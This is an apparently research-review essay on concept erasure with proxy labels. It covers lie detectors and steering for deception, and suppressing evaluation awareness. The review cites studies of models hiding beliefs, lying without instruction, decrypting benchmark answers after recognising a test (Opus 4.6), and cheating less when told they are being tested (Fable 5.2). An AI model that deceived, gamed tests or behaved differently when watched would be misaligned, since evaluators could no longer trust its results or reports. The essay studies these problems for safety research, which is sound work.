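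This loss can be estimated before erasing anything. Suppose the linear task scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and the diagnosis probe has an AUC of A within each tube group. For pairs that follow the association (a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube, compared with a patient with neither), the AUC after LEACE is Φ((1−Δ)·Φ⁻¹(A)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the opposite pairs (a collapsed lung without a tube, compared with a tube without a collapsed lung), 1−Δ becomes 1+Δ. With A = 0.886 and Δ = 0.77, these AUCs are 0.61 and 0.98. The overall AUC falls because the first kind of pair is far more common. For the X-rays, the full version of this calculation gave a predicted loss of 0.146 in overall AUC from such pairs, and the measured loss was 0.128.

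#### Erasing within each task class

He et al. propose task-conditional LEACE as an alternative. It computes the covariance between the representation and Z separately for W=0 and W=1, then removes the one- or two-dimensional subspace that the two resulting covariance vectors span, using the same whitening as ordinary LEACE.

Fitting the eraser requires labels for both W and Z, but it then applies the same edit to every vector, so new images need no labels. Within each class of W, the average vector no longer depends on Z, but across the whole dataset, a linear probe can still learn as much about Z as the diagnosis implies.

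On the X-rays, task-conditional LEACE recovered 76% of the linear probe's loss without increasing leakage within diagnosis groups. It didn't reduce that leakage either, because neither eraser guards against neural networks, which the attacker could use. An audit of the whole dataset would wrongly rank task-conditional LEACE as the leakier method, at 0.857 against 0.804.

Some of the remaining leakage came from fitting the eraser on other patients' images. When He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the images to be released, a linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE. After task-conditional LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, as the theory predicts.

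Choosing the attacker badly can also hide leakage. He and colleagues selected attackers by overall performance because too few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung to select them by performance within diagnosis groups. For two other image models, this method sometimes picked a linear attacker, giving within-group AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648. Using only the neural network gave 0.723 and 0.731.

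#### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To test how general the problem was, He and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, which contains 202,599 celebrity photographs. They used 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. After LEACE, the average AUC within task classes ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across the four image models. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original within-class leakage, measured as the AUC's distance from 0.5.

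Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two-thirds of the linear probe's loss on pairs of images that differed in both attributes. For the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The planned test of this benefit across all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Task-conditional LEACE also had slightly lower leakage within task classes than LEACE.

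The evidence from realistic data is limited to one medical pair, tubes and collapsed lungs in X-rays. Only about 34 images in each test fold showed a tube without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues had also explored the X-ray data before fixing their analysis plan. They studied only yes-or-no labels and linear erasers, and their confidence intervals don't include the variation from retraining the probes.

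#### What carries over to proxy labels

Experts marked the chest tubes on the X-rays, so this study didn't rely on proxy labels, but its proof holds for any label, including L. If L and W are associated, an eraser fitted on L can't hide L both overall and within task classes without losing the linear task signal. The advice to test within task classes also applies when only proxy labels exist.

Task-conditional erasure has an advantage over ordinary LEACE when the proxy's flip rates differ between task classes but its errors are otherwise random. For example, an annotator might overlook chest tubes more often when the lung looks normal. The errors then depend on W, which the representation encodes, so the direction ordinary LEACE erases tilts toward the task. Within each task class, however, Cov(X,L) is still Cov(X,Z) multiplied by that class's value of r. Task-conditional LEACE uses only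 the directions of these vectors, so with enough data it finds the right ones as long as neither r is zero.

Testing with proxy labels is harder within task classes because the target may be very rare in one of them. Only about 1% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung showed a tube. If 5% of the tube labels had been flipped at random, q₁ − q₀ in that group would be 0.17, and a true AUC of 0.77 would measure as 0.55 against the proxy labels. Gold labels are useful in such a group, and it makes sense to collect extra positives there instead of sampling at random.

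### Checking behaviour

A model's behaviour when it runs on edited activations is another kind of evidence. If removing a supposed deception direction makes answers more honest, the first step is to check whether any edit of similar size would have done the same, before concluding that the direction represents deception. A random-direction control for this check should use the same layers, remove the same number of directions, and change the activations by the same mean squared amount. Matching only the number of directions can make the control too weak, because in d dimensions a random direction accounts for only 1/d of the total variance on average, and a direction fitted on labels may account for much more.

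A result can be misleading even when it clearly beats a random control. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a well-known method for making a language model more truthful, using Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a difference-in-means direction to their outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads was much better than editing random ones at producing answers that were both truthful and informative (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random edits often had no noticeable effect.

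Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by fine-tuning the edit to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. Edits at the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but in many cases edits at random heads did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, they found five where editing a single head was as effective as fine-tuning all the heads, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

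So the original comparison mainly showed that a simple edit works better where its direction is easy to estimate. The selected heads were still slightly better at raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test, so they may have some connection with the model's knowledge. Wang and Veitch were testing where a model represents truthfulness, not whether a label captures it. But if edits in many unrelated places can produce the same behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence that an edit acted on the right concept. A fair control should be optimised as much as the edit it is compared with.

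Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal general damage, such as worse predictions on ordinary text or lower scores on a knowledge test. They are less likely to reveal whether the eraser removed information specific to the proxy, because a general benchmark may hardly use the feature that the proxy's errors correlate with. If the proxy for race is dialect, the test set needs sentences in African-American English that the model must parse correctly. If there are enough gold labels to fit another eraser, running the same tests with it would show how much of the damage comes from the proxy.

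The most informative test cases are those where the proxy and the target disagree, such as Black authors who write standard English. These cases are rare when the proxy is accurate, so a random sample of gold labels will contain few of them. The average over that sample can therefore look good even if the edit fails on nearly all the cases where proxy and target disagree.

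## Removing deception when the labels come from instructed lying

Erasing deception from a model's activations requires labels for which responses are deceptive. Researchers usually get these by telling the model to lie and using the instruction as the label. In the model with the most direct comparison, the directions for instructed and unprompted deception partly overlap, and steering with one direction strongly affects the other kind of deception. But no published study appears to have fitted an eraser on instructed lies and then measured its effect on unprompted deception.

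### Why gold labels are scarce

Whether a response is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends, which a transcript doesn't show. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. If two models use the same words to deny having a hidden goal, but only one knows it has that goal, only that one is lying.

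Datasets use stand-ins for strategic deception, such as an instruction to lie, a role that calls for lying, or another model's verdict on the answer. Smith and colleagues argue that none of these reliably identifies it. One reason is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding by reflex, like the dog. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

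Role-play can also make it hard to tell lying from fiction. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in character and added stage directions such as "I snap to attention". MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such a prompt, it often answered "AI safety researcher", an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users.

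A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. But it readily dropped its MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was a mistake rather than a lie.

If the proxy label L is the instruction to lie and the concept Z is strategic deception, role-play and reflexes are false positives, and unprompted lies are false negatives. An instructed dataset contains no unprompted lies, so the flip rate b can look like zero there. Unprompted lies appear only later, in the data the eraser is meant for.

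### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem:

- **Label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** These are easier to produce, but the labels still depend on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line spoken in character counts.
- **Use the chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A written plan to mislead someone is clear evidence. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector might learn to recognise only the written kind.
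- **Train a belief into the model, or train it to lie.** Fine-tuning shapes what a model outputs, and researchers still have to check what it believes. The better it hides a belief, the harder that is.
- **Study deception in realistic tasks**, where a model's actions can contradict its statements. Such cases also have more innocent explanations to rule out.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies generalise.**

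Smith and colleagues accept that deception detectors might generalise, since steering often works reasonably well with a direction from a single pair of prompts. But they argue that nobody can verify this without clear examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need such evidence before, say, pausing a deployment because a detector had fired. They also expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms inside a model. If so, an eraser fitted on one kind could leave the others intact.

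### Does detection generalise?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) built a test set with better evidence of what the models believe. It trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief and checked that the belief appeared in the chain of thought. One version believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

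Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. On prompted lies, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) ranged from 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because they had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Earlier tests on such models are therefore hard to interpret, whether the detectors passed or failed.

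The best evidence for generalisation came four months later, in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Responses were mostly labelled false if they contradicted something established earlier in the conversation, which requires no knowledge of the model's hidden beliefs. The researchers then tested the probes on models with hidden goals, where Cooney and colleagues' probes had done poorly. Two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. With the chain of thought removed, the best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

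Easy labels can work for detecting lies about hidden beliefs if the training data are large and varied enough. This is weaker evidence that they would work for erasure, because an eraser has to remove every signal that a probe could use, while a detector needs only one that the different kinds of lie share. The best probe in *Telling FIBS* was also a small transformer that read many tokens and six layers at once, so its success doesn't show that a linear eraser fitted on the same labels would remove what it detected.

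*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), also from FAR.AI, shows how badly a simpler detector can fail. The researchers trained linear probes on truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. Overall, the probes had AUCs of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But the researchers had told the models to deceive in most of the deceptive test cases. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were unprompted.

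They then measured how often a probe scored a deceptive answer above the truthful answer to the same question:

| Model and training data for the probe | Unprompted deception |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, the model's own answers | 0.61 |
| 8 billion parameters, a fixed dataset | 0.54 |
| 70 billion parameters, the model's own answers | 0.72 |
| 70 billion parameters, a fixed dataset | 0.53 |

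The same measure ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's.

The labels may explain some of the misses. The researchers note that the missed lies are subtle and that several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In one case, both answers admit that explosives passed through a checkpoint undetected, and the detector scores both at 0.09, which is hard to call a detector failure. Still, these results show that a high overall score can hide near-chance performance on the kind of deception that matters most.

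### Instructed and unprompted deception in one model

Luikham compared instructed and unprompted deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt stated a fact and then asked about it. In the instructed case, one line told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate something or to omit relevant information. In the unprompted case, the prompt only gave the model a motive to deceive. In one scenario, for example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller language model, judged the unprompted answers, so both sets of labels are proxies.

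#### Directions and probes

Luikham computed difference-in-means directions from the response tokens. At layer 35 of 80, the instructed and unprompted directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Random directions in 8,192 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.011, so instructed and unprompted deception clearly share something.

But the overlap is only partial. Deleting the instructed direction by ordinary projection would leave 85% of the distance between the average honest and fabricated unprompted answers, and 90% of the distance for omission. If the cosines were the same after whitening, the surviving-share formula implies that LEACE would leave 73% of the linearly explained variance for fabrication and 81% for omission.

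Probes transferred better from unprompted to instructed deception than the other way round. A probe trained on unprompted answers had a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on instructed ones, compared with 100% for a probe trained on instructed answers. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 89.3% on unprompted answers, compared with 93.4% for one trained on unprompted deception. Both transferred probes therefore kept more than 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the setting being tested.

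The difference was much larger when probes had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed answers recognised only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions, while those trained on unprompted answers recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Luikham suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have kept the unprompted probes from relying on features specific to one setting. Another likely reason is that a probe trained on instructed data can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, which is absent from the unprompted data.

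Differences between the tests may explain why Luikham reported 89.3% while the results in *Scaling Trends* were near chance. Luikham dropped answers that mixed the two types of deception equally, and compared honest and deceptive answers from different scenarios. *Scaling Trends* compared answers to the same question, so a probe couldn't raise its score by detecting which scenarios tend to elicit deception. The deceptive answers in *Scaling Trends* also seem to have been subtler.

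#### Steering

Luikham then steered the model by adding or subtracting each direction at layers 19 to 32 while it answered the unprompted prompts. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for omission. Without steering, the answers averaged 6.2 for fabrication and 49.7 for omission.

| Direction | Fabrication, subtracted | Omission, subtracted | Fabrication, added | Omission, added |
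|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, last prompt token | 1.3 | 17.4 | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Unprompted, last prompt token | 3.6 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, response tokens | 2.0 | 26.3 | 41.0 | 70.6 |
| Unprompted, response tokens | 20.4 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 77.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 44.7–59.9 | 3.9–7.3 | 37.1–51.7 |

Because fabrication was rare to begin with, Luikham also separately examined the answers that had originally scored at least 50 for fabrication. Subtracting the instructed direction brought 97% of them below 50, compared with 86% for the unprompted direction and an average of 35% for random directions. The 35% is unsurprising because almost any disturbance will lower some scores in a group selected for high ones.

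The samples are too small to show that the instructed direction suppresses fabrication better than the unprompted one. The percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 answers, which would give 95% intervals of 83% to 99% and 69% to 95%. The judge is also imperfect. On 120 answers, its verdicts on whether an answer was deceptive matched a human rater's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. Agreement was lower on the most strongly steered answers, which were often less coherent.

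Steering also did some general damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.81 to about 7.3 when Luikham subtracted the instructed directions. Random directions of the same length raised it only to about 5.2, so they are a weak control for general disruption. A better argument against general damage as the explanation for reduced deception is that adding the instructed directions increased deception, even though it also raised perplexity.

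#### Reading and steering use different directions

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, not from where the cosines were about 0.5. At that token, the instructed and unprompted directions had cosines of only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission at layer 35. The overlap may differ in the layers that Luikham steered, but two directions that look almost unrelated at layer 35 both greatly reduced omission. If a model has several directions that can make it more or less honest, deleting one may leave the others working.

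Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will change behaviour. Probes could hardly detect unprompted deception at the last prompt token, with a balanced accuracy of 53%, yet the direction from that token reduced omission to 14.0. Probes worked well on the response tokens, but when Luikham subtracted the unprompted direction found there, the fabrication score tripled. A change in behaviour is also weak evidence about what a probe can still detect.

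### When the label tracks obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues investigated what lie detectors learn from their training data. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Smith and colleagues might not call a flat-earther's answers deceptive, so which detectors fail depends partly on the target concept.

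In the original prompts, every false answer followed a character description, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. Most of the existing probes seemed to do well when they could use this cue. To remove it, Von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answer after the same description. They also built a test in which the true answer broke an instruction. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where values below 0.5 mean a probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful.

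| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructed lies, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
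| Facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Using the same prompt for truthful and dishonest answers stopped the probe from relying on the prompt, but it still did not separate honesty from obedience. An eraser fitted on such labels would probably have the same problem. In the covariance identity, obedience would contribute to E[Cov(X,L|Z)], so LEACE would remove some information about whether an answer follows instructions and leave some information about deception.

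The last row of the table shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer goes against the prompt and is also very unlikely. The labels still mark whether the answer is true. The probe's perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, since they designed the data to separate truth from obedience, but it also did best with the character prompts. Similar examples could improve the data for an eraser.

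This approach works only for confounders that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on tests for obedience, answer likelihood and a character's private beliefs. Yet its AUC with the shared character prompts was only 0.171, so some other confounder must have affected it.

### Steering is not erasure

Steering subtracts the same vector from every activation at a layer: x′ = x − αu, where u is the direction and α sets the strength. This doesn't change the positions of honest and deceptive activations relative to each other, so a probe refitted on the steered activations can do exactly as well as before. Luikham's results therefore show that steering along a direction can change behaviour, but they don't show that the model has lost any information about deception.

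*LEACE* hides the label from linear probes but doesn't push the model towards honesty. If half of the examples are lies, it sets the component that predicts lying halfway between the honest and deceptive averages, where the model's behavior is hard to predict. To get both effects, one could erase the component and then shift it to the honest average in every activation, but only tests of the model's answers would show whether that works.

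Partial overlap is much less of a problem for steering than for erasure. A direction only half aligned with the right one can still push the model the right way, and a stronger push can partly make up for the poor alignment. But erasing the same direction again doesn't help, because the rest of the concept lies along directions that the labels didn't identify.

### What the closest experiments tested

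*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to erasing instructed deception. The researchers asked models to argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then used INLP to remove the difference from the activations. Probes fell to chance only after about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. They conclude that many directions encode deception, but the number of rounds partly reflects the method, since INLP often needs many rounds where LEACE needs one. Boxo and colleagues didn't measure the edit's effect on the models' answers or test it on unprompted deception, and they acknowledge that asking models to argue for wrong answers may not capture true deception.

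In an earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) erased truth instead of deception. They prompted Llama 2 to answer true-or-false questions either honestly or dishonestly, then used oracle LEACE to remove information about whether each statement was true, five layers at a time, from the last 15 tokens. Erasure noticeably changed accuracy at only a few groups of layers, mainly 19–23 and 25–29. Even complete erasure wouldn't have made the lying model honest. A model needs to represent whether a statement is true both to answer correctly and to reliably give the opposite answer, so losing that information should push it towards guessing under either instruction.

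Campbell and colleagues also found that many probes for truth worked under both honest and dishonest instructions up to about layer 23. In later layers, some probes trained on honest answers were only about 10% accurate on dishonest ones, because the direction had reversed. If an eraser for truth were fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of answers from these layers, the covariances between the representations and the truth labels could cancel. LEACE would then remove almost nothing, although a probe could still easily read the truth from either set of answers alone.

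Other experiments changed behaviour without fitting an eraser. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), switching off 12 of a model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of prompted lying to its rate of accidental factual errors. Although the researchers chose the heads for their effect on prompted lies, the edit also reduced deception in some longer conversations. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B in a game that rewards players for lying about which side they are on. The researchers turned up or down individual features that an automatic method had labelled as deception-related, but the model kept lying. They suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or that the features miss the mechanism behind strategic lying.

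Cooney and colleagues' verified models would make a good test for an eraser. A researcher could fit LEACE on instructed lies in one of these models, then train a new probe on the model's verified lies to see how much information about deception remains. Running the edited model would show whether it still denies its hidden belief. Comparing the results with those of a second eraser, fitted on some of the verified lies, would show how much of the first eraser's shortfall comes from using instructions as labels. The edited model should also still use the belief in ordinary tasks, such as choosing feminine forms in a French translation. If it no longer did, the eraser might have removed the belief instead of the deception, making the model's denial true.

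## Removing awareness of being tested when the labels come from prompt type

Situational awareness is a language model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public. Researchers have mostly studied one part of it, evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Erasing it requires examples of inputs that the model takes for tests and inputs that it doesn't. Researchers usually substitute benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. These differ in many other ways, so an eraser fitted on them would probably remove information about a prompt's format and leave much of the awareness. Steering has changed how models behave in tests, but this doesn't show that the models have stopped recognising the tests.

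### Why evaluators want to suppress it

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave much the same outside it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme failure on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answers.

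Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, describes giving two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Telling the models in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. It had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and peralice calls it tentative, but an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the added line.

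Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Later in 2026, Anthropic's automated investigators linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

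*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside organisation that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. If evaluators could remove this awareness during a test, they could see how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real.

### A test, or what the model takes for one

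The target concept Z is whether the model takes an input to be a test, while the proxy label L usually records whether the input came from a benchmark. A user may paste an exam question into a chat, and an evaluator may write a test that looks like an ordinary request. If the model hasn't noticed that such a request is a test, it has no awareness of being tested to suppress. Even a perfect record of which prompts were tests would therefore be only a proxy for Z.

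Gold labels for evaluation awareness are hard to get because signs of it rarely appear in models' answers. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each of six open models to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Labels based on these answers would include very few positive examples and would miss any awareness that doesn't appear in the text.

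*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to look for unspoken awareness without labels. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a text description, and another copy reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such descriptions could supply labels for an eraser, but they would need checking too, because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

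### Crossing format with context

Devbunova tested what the usual contrast teaches a probe. The design varies two things separately: the context, meaning whether a prompt is there to test the model or to get help from it, and the format, meaning whether it follows a rigid benchmark template or is free-form text. This gives four groups of prompts:

- **Benchmark-format tests** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam and maths questions.
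- **Free-form requests** were the first messages of ShareGPT conversations, which real users had with a chatbot.
- **Benchmark-format requests** were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems.
- **Free-form tests** were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

Devbunova trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The usual kind of probe was trained only on benchmark-format tests and free-form requests. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

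| Group | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark-format requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Free-form tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe tracked format almost perfectly and did not track context. The first two rows do not show this because format and context agree on every example there. In that data, the flip rates a and b both look like zero, and the within-class test for random errors can't be run because no example has a wrong label. The mistakes appear only after adding the missing combinations, where format and context disagree.

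Several controls support the conclusion that the template matters. The median benchmark question was originally 248 characters long and the median chat request 113, so Devbunova selected requests with a matching distribution of lengths. When requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone without a template, almost none were classified as tests. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%. The results hardly varied between layers.

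### Does the better probe recognise tests or datasets?

Training on all four groups seems to fix the problem, but both groups of requests come from ShareGPT and both groups of tests come from elsewhere. A probe that recognised ShareGPT's topics and phrasing could produce the same results without representing context. The probe was scored on examples from the same datasets it was trained on, so its scores can't rule this out.

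The 100% on free-form tests makes this explanation more likely. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so it would be surprising if the model took every such line for one. These lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the usual contrast. The usual probe's 0% on this group is weak evidence of failure, because 0% is the right answer about Z if the model doesn't take these lines for tests.

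The 94.5% on benchmark-format requests may also reflect either the layout alone or the model's conclusion from the layout that it is being tested. The model can judge the context only from the prompt, so a chat message rewritten as a question with four lettered options may well look like a test to it. Adding a credible statement that the question comes from a real user could help distinguish these explanations, because it should change a representation of the model's belief but not a representation of layout.

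Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, got a very different result for other safety tests. They built their main probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from contrasting pairs of short prompts instead of benchmarks and chats. It had an AUC of 0.816 on questions about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.517 for random directions. On four datasets for studying deception, it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests.

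The results don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts differ. But if someone used one of these probes to decide which safety tests need editing, the answer would depend heavily on how the probe was trained. A better check would be to leave whole datasets out of training. For example, researchers could train a probe on MMLU and ShareGPT, then test whether it can distinguish a different benchmark from a different collection of chats when both are in the same format.

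### What an eraser would remove

Devbunova didn't fit an eraser, but we can work out roughly what one would do from the design. Let c be the difference that context makes to the average representation and g the difference that format makes, and suppose the two add. The usual contrast compares benchmark-format tests with free-form requests, so its difference-in-means direction is c + g. With four groups of equal size, the format differences cancel and the direction is c.

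Suppose c and g are perpendicular in whitened coordinates and g is three times as long as c. LEACE fitted on the usual contrast projects out the direction c + g. The share of the squared context difference that survives is

|g|² / (|c|² + |g|²) = 9/10,

and the surviving share of the squared format difference is only 1/10. The edit would therefore remove most of the information about format and little of the information about context. The factor of three is invented, but the usual probe's results suggest that format does dominate.

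The edit makes the averages of benchmark-format tests and free-form requests equal, so an audit of the fitting data with the usual labels would find nothing left. But a free-form test would keep about 95% of its original distance from a free-form request (the square root of 9/10). Evaluators who don't want a model to recognize their tests tend to make them look like ordinary requests, and the edit would barely affect such tests.

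Erasing information about question format could also make test results misleading. A model that can no longer detect the format might choose among the options less reliably or fail to answer in the required form. An evaluator might mistake these errors for behaviour that the model normally hides during tests.

Fitting the eraser on all four groups would solve the format problem. But if the better probe actually detects which dataset a prompt came from, c mostly consists of whatever distinguishes ShareGPT from the benchmarks, such as users' typical topics. The eraser would then remove those differences instead of awareness of being tested, and a nonlinear eraser would remove more of them.

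### Several measures that don't agree

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) compares several ways of measuring awareness in 37 open models from seven families. In the first, the models classified conversation transcripts as tests or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

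They then used Devbunova's four groups of prompts. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 on the transcripts fell to 0.508 and 0.491. These two classified prompts by format, much as the usual probe does. The probe trained on all four groups had scored far better on the same data than any model did when asked directly. Perhaps the activations contain information about the context that the models can't report. But we would also expect this gap if the probe recognised datasets, which a model has no reason to report as a sign of a test.

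Nayan and colleagues argue for the first explanation because representations were more robust to paraphrasing than answers were. They trained probes on questions about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, then paraphrased the prompts. One Gemma model's answer accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes' AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, so the probes don't depend on exact wording. A paraphrase keeps the prompt's subject, though, so a probe that relied on the typical subjects of tests would also keep a high AUC.

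Only one of the 15 correlations between six measures was significant across the models: those better at recognising tests in transcripts were less easily swayed by different framings of harmful requests (−0.79). How well a model recognised tests did not correlate significantly with how well it separated context from format (−0.18) or how well a probe could read the distinction from its activations (−0.11). An edit that lowers one of these measures may not lower the others, so researchers need to specify which one they want to suppress.

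Heidari and colleagues found a similar split between layers of the same model. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated real chats from MASK prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but the AUC was below chance at some other layers. Because each pair keeps topic and style the same, this direction is less likely to reflect format than one fitted on benchmarks and chats.

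The direction did not predict which prompts would make a model mention a test. The strongest correlation between a prompt's score on the direction and the judge's rating of the answer was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than with random directions. Few answers mentioned a test, so even a good measure of awareness might show only a weak correlation.

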